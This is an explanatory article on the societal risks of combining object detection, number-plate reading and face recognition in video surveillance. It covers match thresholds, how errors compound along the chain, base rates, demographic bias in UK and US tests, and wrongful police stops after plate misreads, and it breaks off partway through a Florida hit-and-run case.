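# Societal risks of video surveillance that combines object detection, plate reading and person recognition

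## The steps from a camera picture to a name

For most of the history of video surveillance, people looked at recordings after something had happened, or a guard watched dozens of live pictures at once and missed much of what was in them. Software now does much of this work. It finds people and vehicles in each picture, reads number plates, compares faces with stored photographs, and notifies someone when a result fits a rule or matches an entry on a list.

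Getting from a camera picture to a name usually takes several models. One finds objects, another reads plates, another handles faces, and a database supplies the names. Together, these models and lookups form a surveillance chain, in which each step uses the output of the one before. Much of the dispute about these systems concerns the recognition step, which links a detected person or vehicle to a particular individual. This step may turn a picture of a car into a name, an address and a reason for the police to stop somebody.

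Dumitru and Spînu (2026), in *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance*, estimate that more than one billion cameras are installed worldwide, including those that only record. Counts of plate readers are only slightly more reliable. Seets (2026), in *What We Know*, an analysis for the Pew Research Center, reports that the leading vendor, Flock Safety, has more than 100,000 cameras in the United States and estimates that they helped in over 1 million investigations in 2025. Vendors do not publish camera locations, so the counts rely on maps that volunteers compile. One of those maps showed 133,607 plate readers of all makes in August 2026, according to SlashGear's *How Many Flock Cameras Are In The US?*, and probably missed some.

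Face recognition in public places is smaller in scale but growing. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reports that more than 470,000 people passed fixed cameras during a six-month pilot in Croydon, south London, and that police made 173 arrests, or about one for every 2,700 people. The Metropolitan Police plans to put fixed cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026.

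### One frame through City Sentinel

Commercial vendors seldom disclose the settings inside their products, but researchers often do. *City Sentinel* (Shabir, Fatima and colleagues, 2026) describes the whole chain of steps in a system that handles four cameras at once on one workstation with a consumer graphics card. The system is a university prototype from Pakistan, but most of its parts are standard and appear in many other systems.

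City Sentinel has six detection modules: faces, number plates, fire and smoke, weapons and knives, violence, and road accidents. A separate worker program for each camera takes frames from its live video stream. For fire, knives and firearms, a detector from the YOLO family ("You Only Look Once") processes the frame in a single pass and returns a set of boxes, each with a position, a label such as "knife", and a confidence score. The system discards boxes that score below a set threshold. Detection thus identifies what kind of object is in the picture and where it is. The violence module is cruder and only labels the whole frame as violent or not.

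City Sentinel runs its modules side by side, but many chains branch. *AESOP* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2026) builds a traffic-monitoring chain from public models, starting with one general detector. The chain sends boxes labelled "person" to a face model and boxes labelled "car" to a plate reader, and discards everything else. A fuller version then compares the faces and plates with database entries and uploads the results to the cloud. The first label matters a great deal in a branching chain because it determines which models process that part of the picture.

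All six City Sentinel modules write to one shared database. One table lists enrolled people, and each face match links to the person it matched. Vehicles, fires, weapons and so on have separate tables. A plate record contains the text, the camera, the time and a confidence score. An operator's dashboard fetches new results every 1.5 seconds, and the median delay from frame to result is 743 milliseconds. Alerts appear only on that dashboard, so whoever is sitting there does the human check, which means reviewing an alert before anyone acts on it.

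Face records and plate records in the shared database both include a camera and a time. Anyone who can search the database can match the two to see which enrolled person was near which car, and on which days. Together, the stored sightings of one person or vehicle form a movement record.

### How a face becomes a score

The face module first uses its own detector, RetinaFace, to find each face in the frame. Software then crops, rotates and scales each face so that the eyes, nose and mouth sit in standard positions. A second network, ArcFace, converts the resulting image into a list of 512 numbers, called an embedding. No single number corresponds to a feature a person could name, such as the width of the nose. Training adjusts the network so that photographs of the same person produce lists that point in nearly the same direction, while those of different people point in different directions.

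To enrol a person, an operator uploads a photograph, and the software computes its embedding in the same way and stores it under a name. In a small trial with three participants, enrolment took 47 seconds on average. An embedding occupies about 2 kilobytes, so 100,000 enrolled people need about 200 megabytes of memory. Computing requirements put almost no limit on the size of a watchlist, the set of enrolled faces that the system compares with each new face.

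To compare a new face x with an enrolled face y, City Sentinel computes their cosine similarity:

S = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products. Dividing by the product of their lengths removes the effect of size, so S depends only on direction and ranges from −1 to 1. For example, if the lists had three numbers instead of 512, with x = (1, 2, 2) and y = (2, 1, 2), the products would add up to 2 + 2 + 4 = 8. Both lengths would be √(1 + 4 + 4) = 3, so S would be 8/9, or about 0.89. Comparing x with (2, −2, 1) would give a score of 0, because the two directions are at right angles.

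City Sentinel reports a match when S exceeds 0.35. This threshold is far above what chance would produce, even though it allows an angle of up to about 70 degrees between the two lists. In 512 dimensions, two random directions are almost always close to perpendicular, and their scores are rarely more than 0.1 from zero. But the lists for faces do not point in random directions, and relatives or people who look alike can score well above zero. A score of 0.35 also does not mean there is a 35 percent chance that the two faces belong to the same person.

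Other systems use different thresholds. *Drishti AI-Event Guardian* (2026), a design for finding missing people at mass gatherings, uses the same kind of embedding with a cosine threshold of 0.72, an angle of about 44 degrees. Its designers chose that value using 200 test pairs. In that test, 93 percent of the reported matches were correct, and the system found 81 percent of the true matches. Dumitru and Spînu require both a distance between the embeddings below 1.0 and a cosine above 0.4. Because their system scales every embedding to length one, the cosine equals 1 minus half the squared distance, so a distance below 1.0 always means a cosine above 0.5. The second condition therefore never rejects a face that the first has accepted, and the effective threshold is a cosine of 0.5.

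The three values come from different networks and test pictures, so they cannot be used to rank the systems exactly by strictness. In each system, somebody chose the line between "match" and "no match." A looser threshold produces more false alerts, in which the system misidentifies someone. A stricter one produces more missed matches, in which an enrolled person passes without an alert. When Dumitru and Spînu tightened their distance limit from 1.0 to 0.8, the share of enrolled people whom the system named correctly fell from about 97 to 83 percent. The system accepted no strangers as enrolled people at any setting they tried, so their test does not show how loosening the limit increases false alerts. City Sentinel uses its threshold of 0.35 for every camera in all lighting conditions, which Shabir and colleagues list as a limitation.

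### How a plate becomes text

Plate reading turns the picture of a number plate into text. The systems are called ALPR (automated license plate readers) in the United States and ANPR (automatic number plate recognition) in Britain. In nearly all of them, a detector finds the plate and cuts it out, and a text reader then processes only the cut-out. City Sentinel uses a YOLO model as the detector and EasyOCR, a free text-recognition program, as the text reader.

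*Real-Time Automatic License Plate Recognition Using YOLOv8, SORT Tracking* (Mobeen, 2026) describes the steps for British plates. The software detects a car, motorcycle, bus or truck and follows it from frame to frame. A second detector looks for the plate within the vehicle's box. The program then converts the plate image to black and white and passes it to EasyOCR. EasyOCR's network reads the image from left to right, gives each narrow slice a score for every possible character, and merges neighbouring slices that have the same character.

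The program then checks the text against the national format, which in Britain is two letters, two digits and three letters. If the text is ABS10XY, the program changes the S to 5 because the third character must be a digit, and the zero to O because the fifth must be a letter. The result is AB51OXY. These substitutions correct common confusions between letters and digits, but they only guarantee that the text looks like a plate. If the program has mistaken one letter for another, the wrong text still passes the check and may belong to another car.

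Some systems reduce this risk by reading the same plate several times. Dumitru and Spînu's system collects at least three valid readings as the car moves through the picture and combines them in a vote that gives more weight to readings with higher confidence. City Sentinel treats each frame separately.

A plate comparison has no equivalent of the 0.35, because the text either matches an entry in the hotlist, the set of plate numbers that trigger an alert, or it does not. City Sentinel, as its designers describe it, stores the plates it reads without comparing them with a hotlist. Live Science's *Cameras have quietly appeared in thousands of US cities* describes American police networks that send vehicle data to cloud storage, where software can flag a car that also appears in the National Crime Information Center, the federal crime database, and instantly alert the local police. Linking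 a plate to a person takes one more lookup, in the vehicle register, which gives the registered keeper, who may not have been the driver.

Newer designs merge some of these stages. *Video-Based Vehicle Surveillance in the Wild* (Parsa, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested general vision-language models, which take pictures and written instructions together, on smartphone footage from a Texas campus. The models reported the plate in response to one instruction and the make and model in response to another. The best results were 91.67 percent correct for plates and 66.67 percent for make and model. Make and model can expose a misread plate if the register lists a different car. They can also stand in for an unreadable plate, but at this accuracy they are a weak substitute.

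### Three layouts

The same parts serve different purposes depending on how the designer connects them. Li and colleagues built several chains to study computing load. The basic versions contain untrained models, so they show how the parts can be connected but provide no evidence about accuracy.

The expressway system first isolates each vehicle. One module then reads the plate while another classifies what the vehicle is doing, and a final module combines the two results. A fine is correct only if both results are right and refer to the same vehicle.

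In the wildlife chain, a detector sorts animals into broad kinds. Only some kinds go on to a second model, which tells individual animals of one species apart, roughly as a face model does with people. In the version that Li and colleagues tested, only elephants went on to the second model.

Danger alerts can be the simplest. When City Sentinel's fire detector scores above its threshold, the system raises an alert and saves a marked-up picture, without needing to identify anyone in the building. A search for a missing child has to recognise one particular person. Li and colleagues modelled their chain on AMBER alerts, the American public warnings about abducted children. It runs three models at once on each detected person, for identity, age and posture, and a language model writes the alert message from the results. *Drishti AI-Event Guardian* starts from an uploaded photograph instead.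 After a match, it sends every app user in the event area the missing person's picture and the place and time of the sighting, so the people who act on the alert are strangers.

### What each step establishes

News reports often call all of this "facial recognition" or "AI cameras". The operations differ in what they establish about a person:

| Operation | Typical result | Does it single out an individual? |
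|---|---|---|
| Detection | A person is here, in this box | No |
| Classification | The vehicle is a van; the jacket is red | Not by itself |
| Plate reading | AB51OXY | Only with a register or an earlier sighting |
| One-to-one verification | This face matches the claimed identity, or does not | It tests one claimed identity |
| One-to-many identification | The best match on a list, or "unknown" | Yes |
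| Re-identification | The same person passed another camera at 10:12 | Yes, though without a name |
| Inference about behaviour | A fight; an unusual route | No, but it can draw attention to one person |

Verification and identification use the same embeddings and the same formula. Verification compares one face with one record, such as a traveller's face with their passport at a gate. Identification compares one face with every record on a list. *ScoreShield* (2026), a paper on protecting similarity scores, distinguishes two kinds of identification. In closed-set identification, the person is certain to be on the list, so the system only has to find the best match. In open-set identification, the person may not be on the list. Identification by a street camera is always open-set, and nearly everyone who passes the camera is not on the list.

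The threshold matters so much because any ranking has a top entry, whether or not the right person is in it. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) describes searches for each suspect's face in galleries of 500, 5,000 and 24,000 pictures, none of them of the suspect. The highest-scoring image from each search was a lookalike. A system that shows an operator the "best match" without a threshold will also produce a lookalike when the right person is not in its gallery.

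The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition* page lists both a real-time search for people on a watchlist and a tool that an officer starts by taking someone's picture. Dumitru and Spînu's system guards restricted areas, so its database instead lists the people who are allowed in, and an unknown face sets off the alarm. The system also estimates age, gender and emotion, but only for unknown faces.

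Re-identification means linking separate sightings of the same person or vehicle, and it does not require a name. City Sentinel does not follow people between frames, so someone who leaves and returns appears as two events. If that person is enrolled, both events point to the same entry, which links them. Linking sightings of a car takes almost no extra work, because the plate text is the same at every camera. Seets explains that networked plate readers can reconstruct where a vehicle has been over days or weeks.

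Inferring behaviour usually requires more than one frame, since a hug can look like a fight in a still picture. Dumitru and Spînu's model classifies two seconds of video as normal, fight or vandalism. Other tools analyse much longer periods. *Flock's new AI tool lets police search people by movement* (Constantin, 2026) reports on a WIRED investigation into a Flock product that lets police search for people by how they drive, without starting from a plate, name or crime. Such a search reverses the usual order by starting with a pattern of behaviour and then identifying the person.

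### A red jacket and a white van

If an officer types "red jacket, white van" into a search box, the software returns a set of pictures. According to the table, this is classification, and the software does not compare faces or read plates to do it.

Police already run such searches. Flock Safety's *Flock FreeForm* page advertises plain-language search "without facial recognition" and gives the example of a man in a blue shirt and cowboy hat. According to 404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars*, American police departments have searched for people this way at least hundreds of times, sometimes across many hundreds of cameras. One search was for a "heavy-set male with a black and white hat", and others mentioned race or signs of political affiliation.

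Whether a description singles someone out depends on how many people fit it. Suppose 40,000 people pass a town's cameras in a day, one in 100 wears a red jacket, and one in 200 travels in a white van. If the two traits are unrelated, about two people have both. Specifying the street and hour may narrow this to one person. Park, Park and colleagues (2025) designed the search method in *Open-Attribute Person Retrieval* around this effect. It returns every pedestrian who fits a description, regardless of identity. They emphasize rare attributes, such as holding a weapon, because these narrow the set of candidates most.

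The search begins as classification and can end as recognition without any change in the software. If the officer uses the jacket to pick out the same man at the next camera, that is person recognition by clothing, a form of re-identification. On its page, Flock also offers to send an alert "when your suspect appears", which amounts to a watchlist with a description in place of a face. Such a watchlist is unreliable because the man can take off the jacket and someone else can be wearing a similar one. FreeForm also shows results from video and plate readers in one interface. If a plate reader has read the white van's plate, a register lookup supplies the keeper's name.

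## How errors build up along the chain

A surveillance chain runs several models before it produces a name, and each one can make an error. Missed matches increase with the number of steps. False alerts depend more on the number of comparisons the system makes, which grows with the length of the watchlist and the size of the crowd.

### Missed matches

To raise an alert about a listed car, a system has to find the car, find its plate, read the plate correctly and match the text with an up-to-date hotlist. Suppose each step succeeds 95 percent of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all four succeed is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 81 percent, so the system would miss nearly one listed car in five.

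In practice the failures are related, because every step works on the same picture. A plate that is hard to find in the dark is also hard to read. The correct rule for two steps A and B is:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A)

P(B | A) is B's success rate on the pictures that A handled correctly. It is usually higher than B's overall success rate because A has removed many of the worst pictures.

For example, take two steps that each succeed 98 percent of the time by day and 58 percent at night, with one car in five passing at night. Each step averages 90 percent, and multiplying the averages gives 81 percent. Calculating day and night separately shows that the chain catches 96 percent of listed cars by day and 34 percent at night, or 84 percent overall. Multiplying the averages slightly understates the overall rate and hides that the chain misses two out of three listed cars at night.

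The accuracy of City Sentinel, the university prototype, also depends on conditions. Shabir and colleagues report that its face module recognised 91.2 percent of enrolled people when they faced the camera in good light, roughly 75 percent in dim light, and 52 percent when something such as a mask covered part of the face.

A British police test shows which steps cause the losses. For *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*, Mansfield (2023) of the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's measurement institute, tested the software from the Japanese company NEC that the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police use. In the summer of 2022, 405 people, most of them from agencies that supply film extras, walked repeatedly past live police cameras in London and Cardiff. The software later compared the recordings with a watchlist that included their photographs.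 At its default threshold of 0.6, it recognised them on 89 percent of about 4,000 passes.

The same matching algorithm also searched a database of 178,400 images for these people, using still photographs, including selfies. In roughly 4,000 searches, it ranked the right person first every time, and only 13 searches gave that person a score below the threshold of 0.653. The threshold therefore explains hardly any of the losses in the street, nearly all of which must have come from the difficulty of getting a usable face out of the video.

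Crowds were one cause. When more than 70 people a minute walked towards the camera, the hit rate, meaning the share of passes by listed people that led to a correct match, was 85 percent, compared with 91 percent at quieter times. On the busiest day it was 77 percent for people shorter than 170 centimetres and 91 percent for taller people, probably because the crowd hid the shorter ones. In Cardiff, extreme heat made the cameras fail, and staff installed a replacement without the usual adjustments. The comparison step had not changed, but faces appeared smaller and less frontal, and the hit rate dropped until the testers loosened the detection settings.

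Even 89 percent is probably an overestimate, because the testers photographed the participants on the same day they walked past the cameras. Photographs on a real watchlist may be years old. Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, reports a test by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in which one algorithm searched for people whose stored photograph was taken ten years earlier, in their early teens. It missed 15.5 percent of the females and 22.3 percent of the males.

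Tests like these matter because in live use, police can count false alerts, but nobody knows how many people on the watchlist walked past without setting off an alert.

### 85.7 percent of what?

Shabir and colleagues report an accuracy of 85.7 percent for City Sentinel's plate reader. In their results table, they call this "plate read accuracy", which suggests that the program read about 86 plates in 100 correctly, but in the text they call it "character-level" accuracy, which means that 85.7 percent of individual characters were right.

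A current British plate has seven characters. If each character has an independent 85.7 percent chance of being read correctly, the chance of reading the whole plate correctly is 0.857⁷, or about 34 percent.

The figure of 34 assumes that character errors are independent, which again is doubtful. At this character accuracy, a seven-character plate has one wrong character on average. Up to 86 plates in 100 could still be read correctly if the errors fall mainly on a few filthy plates, but hardly any would be usable if the errors are spread evenly, because almost every plate would have one wrong character. Dirt and blur tend to spoil several characters at once, so the real number is probably above 34, but it can't be calculated from the published figure.

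Shabir and colleagues write that automated enforcement usually needs an accuracy above 95 percent, but they don't say whether this refers to whole plates or single characters. If errors are independent, reading 95 percent of whole plates correctly requires reading about 99.3 percent of characters correctly. An accuracy of 95 percent per character produces only about 70 correct plates in 100. The paper also lists a commercial product at 96.2 percent without giving a unit, so a buyer who compares the two percentages may be comparing plates with characters.

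Reading a plate several times helps, but less than it would if the errors were independent. If three independent readings are each right 86 percent of the time, at least two of them will be right about 95 percent of the time. However, mud that covers a character in the first frame also covers it in the next two, so all three readings may contain the same mistake, which a majority vote can't correct.

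City Sentinel's violence module is scored in yet another unit, frames, and labels 82.1 percent of them correctly. A camera that analyses one frame per second would process 86,400 frames a day and, at an error rate of 17.9 percent, mislabel about 15,000 of them. Neighbouring frames often share the same mistake, so there would be fewer separate alarms. In the test data, the accident module had a precision of 79.1 percent and a recall of 76.8 percent, so about one in five of its detections was false and it missed nearly one in four accidents.

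### Why longer watchlists give more false alerts

Every comparison between a passing face and an enrolled one is a chance to be wrong. Let f be the probability that two different people score above the threshold. The probability that a single comparison correctly stays below it is 1 − f. With N faces on the list and independent comparisons, the probability that all of them stay below is (1 − f)^N. The chance of at least one false match is therefore:

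1 − (1 − f)^N

When the result is small, it is close to N × f. The table uses an error rate of one in a million per comparison and a crowd of 30,000 people, about the number who passed the cameras on a typical London day in Mansfield's test. It assumes that none of them are on the list.

| Faces on the watchlist | Chance of a false alert per passer-by | False alerts in a crowd of 30,000 |
|---|---|---|
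| 1,000 | 0.1% | 30 |
| 10,000 | 1.0% | about 300 |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | about 2,900 |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | about 19,000 |

An error rate of one in a million per comparison would make a 10,000-face watchlist unusable on a busy street. The NEC software's error rate was much lower. Mansfield tested it with a list of 178,000 police photographs, far longer than any list then in use, so that errors would be common enough to count. At the default threshold, 12 of about 4,000 passes gave a false match, or 0.3 percent, which implies about one false match per 59 million comparisons. Mansfield estimates one false alert for every 6,000 people with a list of 10,000, and one for every 60,000 with a list of 1,000. Shortening the list cuts false alerts in proportion and leaves the hit rate almost unchanged.

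The formula does not fit every face or every algorithm. Some people's faces resemble many others. One participant's photographs scored above 0.6 against five different strangers, and Mansfield could not find out why. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) adds that some algorithms do not compare the new face with each stored face separately. Some adjust the scores according to who else is on the list, and a few keep the false alert rate roughly flat as the list grows. The false alert rates of these algorithms can only be found by testing them directly.

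Earlier steps in the chain also affect false alerts, because a poor image can lead the system to match the wrong person as well as miss the right one. When Mansfield loosened the detection settings for the London footage, the hit rate rose from 85 to 89 percent, but false matches rose from 10 to 12 because some of the additional faces were poor quality. In an extreme example from Grother, a face image of only 32 by 24 pixels receives a high score against a different person.

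### The same crowd with different error rates

According to the Metropolitan Police's annual report, the force's live face recognition cameras scanned 3,147,436 faces between September 2024 and September 2025 and raised 2,077 alerts, of which 10 were false. The force's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer, according to new report* (2025) gives the false alert rate as 0.0003 percent, which is the share of all faces scanned. The same ten errors are about 0.5 percent of alerts. An officer looking at an alert needs the second figure, because it gives the chance that the alert is wrong.

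Bayes' rule connects the two. Let p be the share of passers-by who are on the watchlist, h the hit rate, and q the chance that someone who is not on the list sets off an alert. The probability that an alert is correct is:

P(listed | alert) = hp / (hp + q(1 − p))

The p in this formula is the base rate. When p is very small, even a small q can produce more false alerts than true ones, because far more people can trigger a false alert than a true one.

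The London force counted 2,067 alerts as correct. If the cameras detected 89 percent of listed people, as in Mansfield's test, about 2,320 of the faces, or roughly one in 1,360, belonged to people on the list. The table applies different error rates to the same crowd. The last column uses City Sentinel's test figures, a hit rate of 91.2 percent and a false positive rate of 2.1 percent.

| | Metropolitan Police, reported | NPL estimate for 10,000 faces | City Sentinel's test rates |
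|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a false alert per face | 1 in 315,000 | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 48 |
| False alerts | 10 | about 525 | about 66,000 |
| Correct alerts | 2,067 | about 2,070 | about 2,120 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 99.5% | 80% | 3% |

City Sentinel's hit rate is slightly higher than the NEC software's, yet 97 of every 100 of its alerts would be wrong, so the hit rate alone is almost no help in judging whether an alert is correct.

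The comparison is rough. City Sentinel's 2.1 percent comes from a test on prepared data, while the London figure comes from real streets, where officers decided which alerts were false. Shabir and colleagues do not give the size of the watchlist behind their figure or say whether 2.1 percent refers to people or to single comparisons. If it refers to comparisons, a watchlist of just 100 faces would produce a false alert for about 88 percent of passers-by. City Sentinel's designers could also presumably reduce false positives by raising the threshold.

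Both columns concern NEC software, and the most likely explanation for the gap between 525 and 10 is a stricter threshold. At 0.64, Mansfield found no false matches in about 4,000 passes, which is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 in 4,000. Scaling that rate down to a list of 10,000 faces would allow up to about 130 false alerts in the London crowd. Ten is well within that range, but the test was too small to predict it. Watchlist sizes may also have differed, and a count of faces may include the same person several times.

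The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition* gives a similar, more recent figure of 12 false alerts among more than three million faces in the previous year. At that rate, any one walk past the cameras is very unlikely to end in a false alert, and almost everyone who faces that risk is a bystander.

### Eight people out of ten

Eight of the ten people whom the London system falsely flagged were Black. The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports that the force attributes this imbalance to "a very small sample size" and says it is not statistically significant. Jasleen Chaggar of Big Brother Watch, a British privacy campaign group, calls the figure "disturbing".

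Ten cases are too few to measure the imbalance precisely. If they were a random sample of the errors this system makes in such crowds, a standard 95 percent confidence interval for the share involving Black people would run from about 44 to 97 percent.

But a small sample can still reveal a large effect. Suppose that everyone ran the same risk of error and that 20 percent of the faces the cameras scanned belonged to Black people. The chance that eight or more of the ten errors would involve Black people would then be about 1 in 13,000. If the share were 40 percent, the chance would be about 1 in 80, and if it were half, about 1 in 18. By the usual 5 percent standard, the result is compatible with equal risk only if Black people made up about half of the crowd or more.

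The published figures do not include that share. The city's overall population is a poor substitute, because the force sends the cameras to areas with more crime, and the people on those streets may differ from Londoners as a whole. The ethnic make-up of the watchlists also affects who is falsely matched. Most false matches occur between people of the same sex and similar ancestry, so a list with many young Black men on it makes false matches more likely for young Black men in the crowd, even if the algorithm is equally accurate for every group.

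NIST illustrates this with a made-up list of 20,000 women and 80,000 men. The algorithm confuses two women once in 100,000 comparisons and two men once in 10 million, and never confuses a woman with a man. By the formula above, about 18 percent of women who are not on the list set off a false alert, compared with 0.8 percent of men, even though women make up only a fifth of the list. The number of false alerts in each group depends on who walks past, who is on the list and how often the algorithm confuses people in that group. The eight out of ten could come from any or all of these, and the force's figures are not enough to tell which.

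### What the threshold does to the gaps

Controlled tests can isolate the algorithm's effect, because the testers know who walked past and can balance the list. Mansfield's long list contained about equal numbers of Asian, Black and White people, and of women and men. At thresholds of 0.60 and above, false matches were so rare that differences between groups were not statistically significant. At 0.56, 33 participants had at least one false match. Of these, 22 were Black, 8 Asian and 3 White, although Black participants made 29 percent of the passes and White participants 45 percent. Mansfield recommended a threshold of 0.6 or higher where possible.

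Readers have interpreted the study differently. The Office of the Policing Chief Scientific Adviser's *Operational testing of facial recognition technology* emphasises that the software has settings at which the differences are not significant. Big Brother Watch (2023) concluded that the technology has significant race and sex biases, which police can reduce by their choice of settings. Both interpretations are fair. Biometric Update's *Metropolitan Police to expand live facial recognition use even amid legal challenge* repeats the finding of no significant bias without mentioning that it holds only at some settings, which is misleading.

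The National Physical Laboratory (NPL) has since used the same participants to test other police software. *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) covers a Cognitec algorithm that British police forces use to search the Police National Database with still images after an event. *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) covers a live system. Both tests used about 180,000 stored images. The table gives the share of searches for unlisted people that produced a false match.

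| Algorithm and threshold | White | Asian | Black | Hit rate, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitec, 0.80 | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 99.0% |
| Cognitec, 0.90 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 91.9% |
| Corsight, 45 | 0.12% | 0.71% | 3.52% | 93.8% |
| Corsight, 50 | 0% | 0.20% | 1.71% | 91.7% |
| Corsight, 55 | 0% | 0.10% | 0.54% | 89.3% |
| Corsight, 63 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 83.1% |

The Cognitec test used good still photographs and the Corsight test used street video, so the rows do not show which product is better. For each product, raising the threshold removes the false matches, which also removes the gap between groups.

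Changing the match threshold can also shift the gap between groups from one type of error to another. At a threshold of 0.90, Cognitec made no false matches, but it found 98 percent of Asian, 91 percent of White and 87 percent of Black participants. At 0.80 it found almost everyone, but it falsely matched 9.9 percent of Black women, compared with 0.4 percent of Black men. An average for all Black people hides most of the problem for Black women.

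A false match in a search of the national database harms someone whose photograph is stored there, because they may become a suspect in a case they have nothing to do with. In the Information Commissioner's Office's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), a deputy head of Britain's data protection regulator called it "disappointing" that nobody had told her office about the bias earlier. According to Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities*, the Home Office responded that it had bought a new algorithm with "no statistically significant bias".

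At threshold 55, Corsight's false match rate was 0.54 percent for Black participants and zero for White participants, but the difference was not statistically significant. There were only seven false alerts, involving three people, and one Black woman accounted for about five of them. The National Physical Laboratory acknowledges that so few alerts cannot reveal a difference between groups, so the test did not show that the rates were equal. At threshold 50 there were 21 false alerts, about 16 of them for Black women, and the difference was statistically significant.

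NPL's verdict on fairness also depends on the length of the list. At threshold 50 and with a list of 18,000 faces, NPL expects a false alert for about 1 in 375 Black women. British police guidance suggests that the rate should be below 1 in 1,000, so NPL classes the system as not equitable. With 1,800 faces, the rate falls to about 1 in 3,700, and the same algorithm passes at the same threshold. Black women still run a much higher risk than White men, but NPL considers the difference unimportant when the risk is this low. The standard is a policy choice, and a police force that scans millions of faces might reasonably choose a stricter one.

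The mix of people police search for can influence who appears in false matches more than the algorithm's own bias does. In the Cognitec test, NPL looked at the top result of each false match at a threshold of 0.7. With equal numbers of search photographs from each group, 37 percent of these results were Black women and 4 percent were White men. When NPL adjusted the mix of search photographs to match police arrests, the share of Black women fell to 9 percent and the share of White men rose to 29 percent.

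NIST's tests include far more algorithms and people. Its December 2025 summary finds that leading algorithms are very accurate, but that their errors are generally spread unevenly across groups. False positives are more common for people born in Africa and Asia, for women, and for the old and the very young, though there are exceptions. One algorithm produced about 200 times as many false positives for East Asian women as for European women. The database held 3.4 times as many East Asian women as Eastern European women, which explains only a small part of that gap. With another algorithm, no group's false positive rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women. Buyers can therefore choose a product whose errors are spread more evenly, and claims that face recognition is or isn't biased are of little use unless they name the product.

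Better cameras will not remove these differences. According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, missed matches depend strongly on the photograph. Poor lighting can leave dark skin underexposed, and a badly adjusted camera catches very tall or short people at an angle. False positive rates differ between groups even with excellent photographs, because the algorithm gives higher similarity scores to pairs of strangers from some groups. One possible cause is that the training data includes too few people from those groups.

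A system normally applies one threshold to everyone because the people in the picture have not yet been identified. NIST advises operators to set the threshold for the group with the highest false positive rate. In the test, raising Corsight's threshold from 55 to 63 removed the last false alerts but lowered the hit rate from 89 to 83 percent. A police force that follows this advice will therefore miss about six more of every 100 listed people who walk past.

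## Wrongful stops and fines that begin with a plate reading

Police stop, and sometimes jail, the wrong people after a plate reading, even though a number plate should be easier to match than a face because each is supposed to be unique within its state. This happens in four ways. The camera can misread a character. The plate can be read correctly but matched to a hotlist entry that is wrong or out of date. A correctly recorded car can have passed near a crime without being involved in it. Or police can trace a plate to its owner when the plate is on another car or someone else is driving. News reports tend to call all four camera errors, although only the first is one.

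### One wrong digit

In February 2026, a Flock camera in Sherwood, Arkansas, misread one digit on the plate of an SUV. Officers ordered a couple out at gunpoint while their six-week-old baby sat alone in the back, and realised their mistake several minutes later. The case appears in *Dozens of Innocent Motorists Have Been Pulled Over* (2026), a study by the Institute for Justice, an American law firm that is suing two cities over their plate readers.

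Characters that look alike cause some of these errors. In Toledo, Ohio, a camera read a 7 as a 2, and police held the driver at gunpoint, set a dog on him and jailed him for several hours. In Morristown, Tennessee, officers detained two grandparents at gunpoint after a camera confused the letter O with a zero. Plate holders and tinted covers can also cause misreadings. *Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field* (Los Angeles Police Commission, Office of the Inspector General, 2026) notes that a plate reader can identify every character correctly but get the state wrong.

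Some false alerts come from how police set up the matching. Schneier on Security's *On Flock License Plate Tracking Cameras* (2026) quotes Flock's explanation of an alert in which the hotlist entry was 34 DTM and the car's plate was 34 10 DTM. The company said the system would have reported a match even if the software had read the 10, because police often have only part of a plate and want an alert whenever those characters appear. Partial entries reduce missed matches but increase false alerts, much as a lower match threshold does in face recognition.

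### A correct reading of a wrong list

Police repeatedly pulled over three Colorado drivers, in Jefferson County, Boulder County and Cherry Hills, in 2025 or 2026 because officers had mistakenly put their plate numbers on a Flock hotlist. Unlike a misread, which usually affects one pass of one camera, a wrong entry can set off an alert at every connected camera until somebody deletes it, and the next officer may not know about the previous stop.

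Other entries were correct when police made them but later became outdated. In 2018, Brian Hofer and his younger brother were driving to their parents' home for Thanksgiving when officers held them at gunpoint, as CBS News' *When license plate readers get it wrong* recounts. Their rental car had once been stolen, and nobody had updated the list after police recovered it.

How long a mistaken entry remains depends on which database it is in. Los Angeles police cars check plates against three databases. Entries in the state's database stay until the agency that made them removes them, and the county sheriff's entries do not expire automatically. Entries that city police type in by hand expire after three days.

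Efforts to catch more wanted cars can also lead to more wrongful stops. The Institute for Justice found that some officers enter several variations of the same plate, partly to allow for misreads. Any of those variations may belong to someone else's car.

It is not always clear which failure occurred. In June 2026, police in Minnesota tracked a motoring journalist for days and then stopped him in a car he was reviewing. 404 Media's *LAPD Regularly Pulled Over Innocent People* attributes the stop to a California police department that had entered the plate as stolen. The Institute for Justice appears to list the same stop as a misread.

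### The black Durango

Just before 10 p.m. on October 4, 2025, a Dodge Durango travelling at more than 100 miles per hour hit a motorcycle and a Ford Focus on Interstate 4 in Florida. The crash killed the motorcyclist, Joaquin Deno, and a couple, Jorge and Nancy Salinas. The driver fled. According to the R Street Institute's *Every Car, Everywhere, All at Once* (2026), investigators searched Flock's network and found a black Durango nearby that belonged to 23-year-old Lindsey Isaacs.

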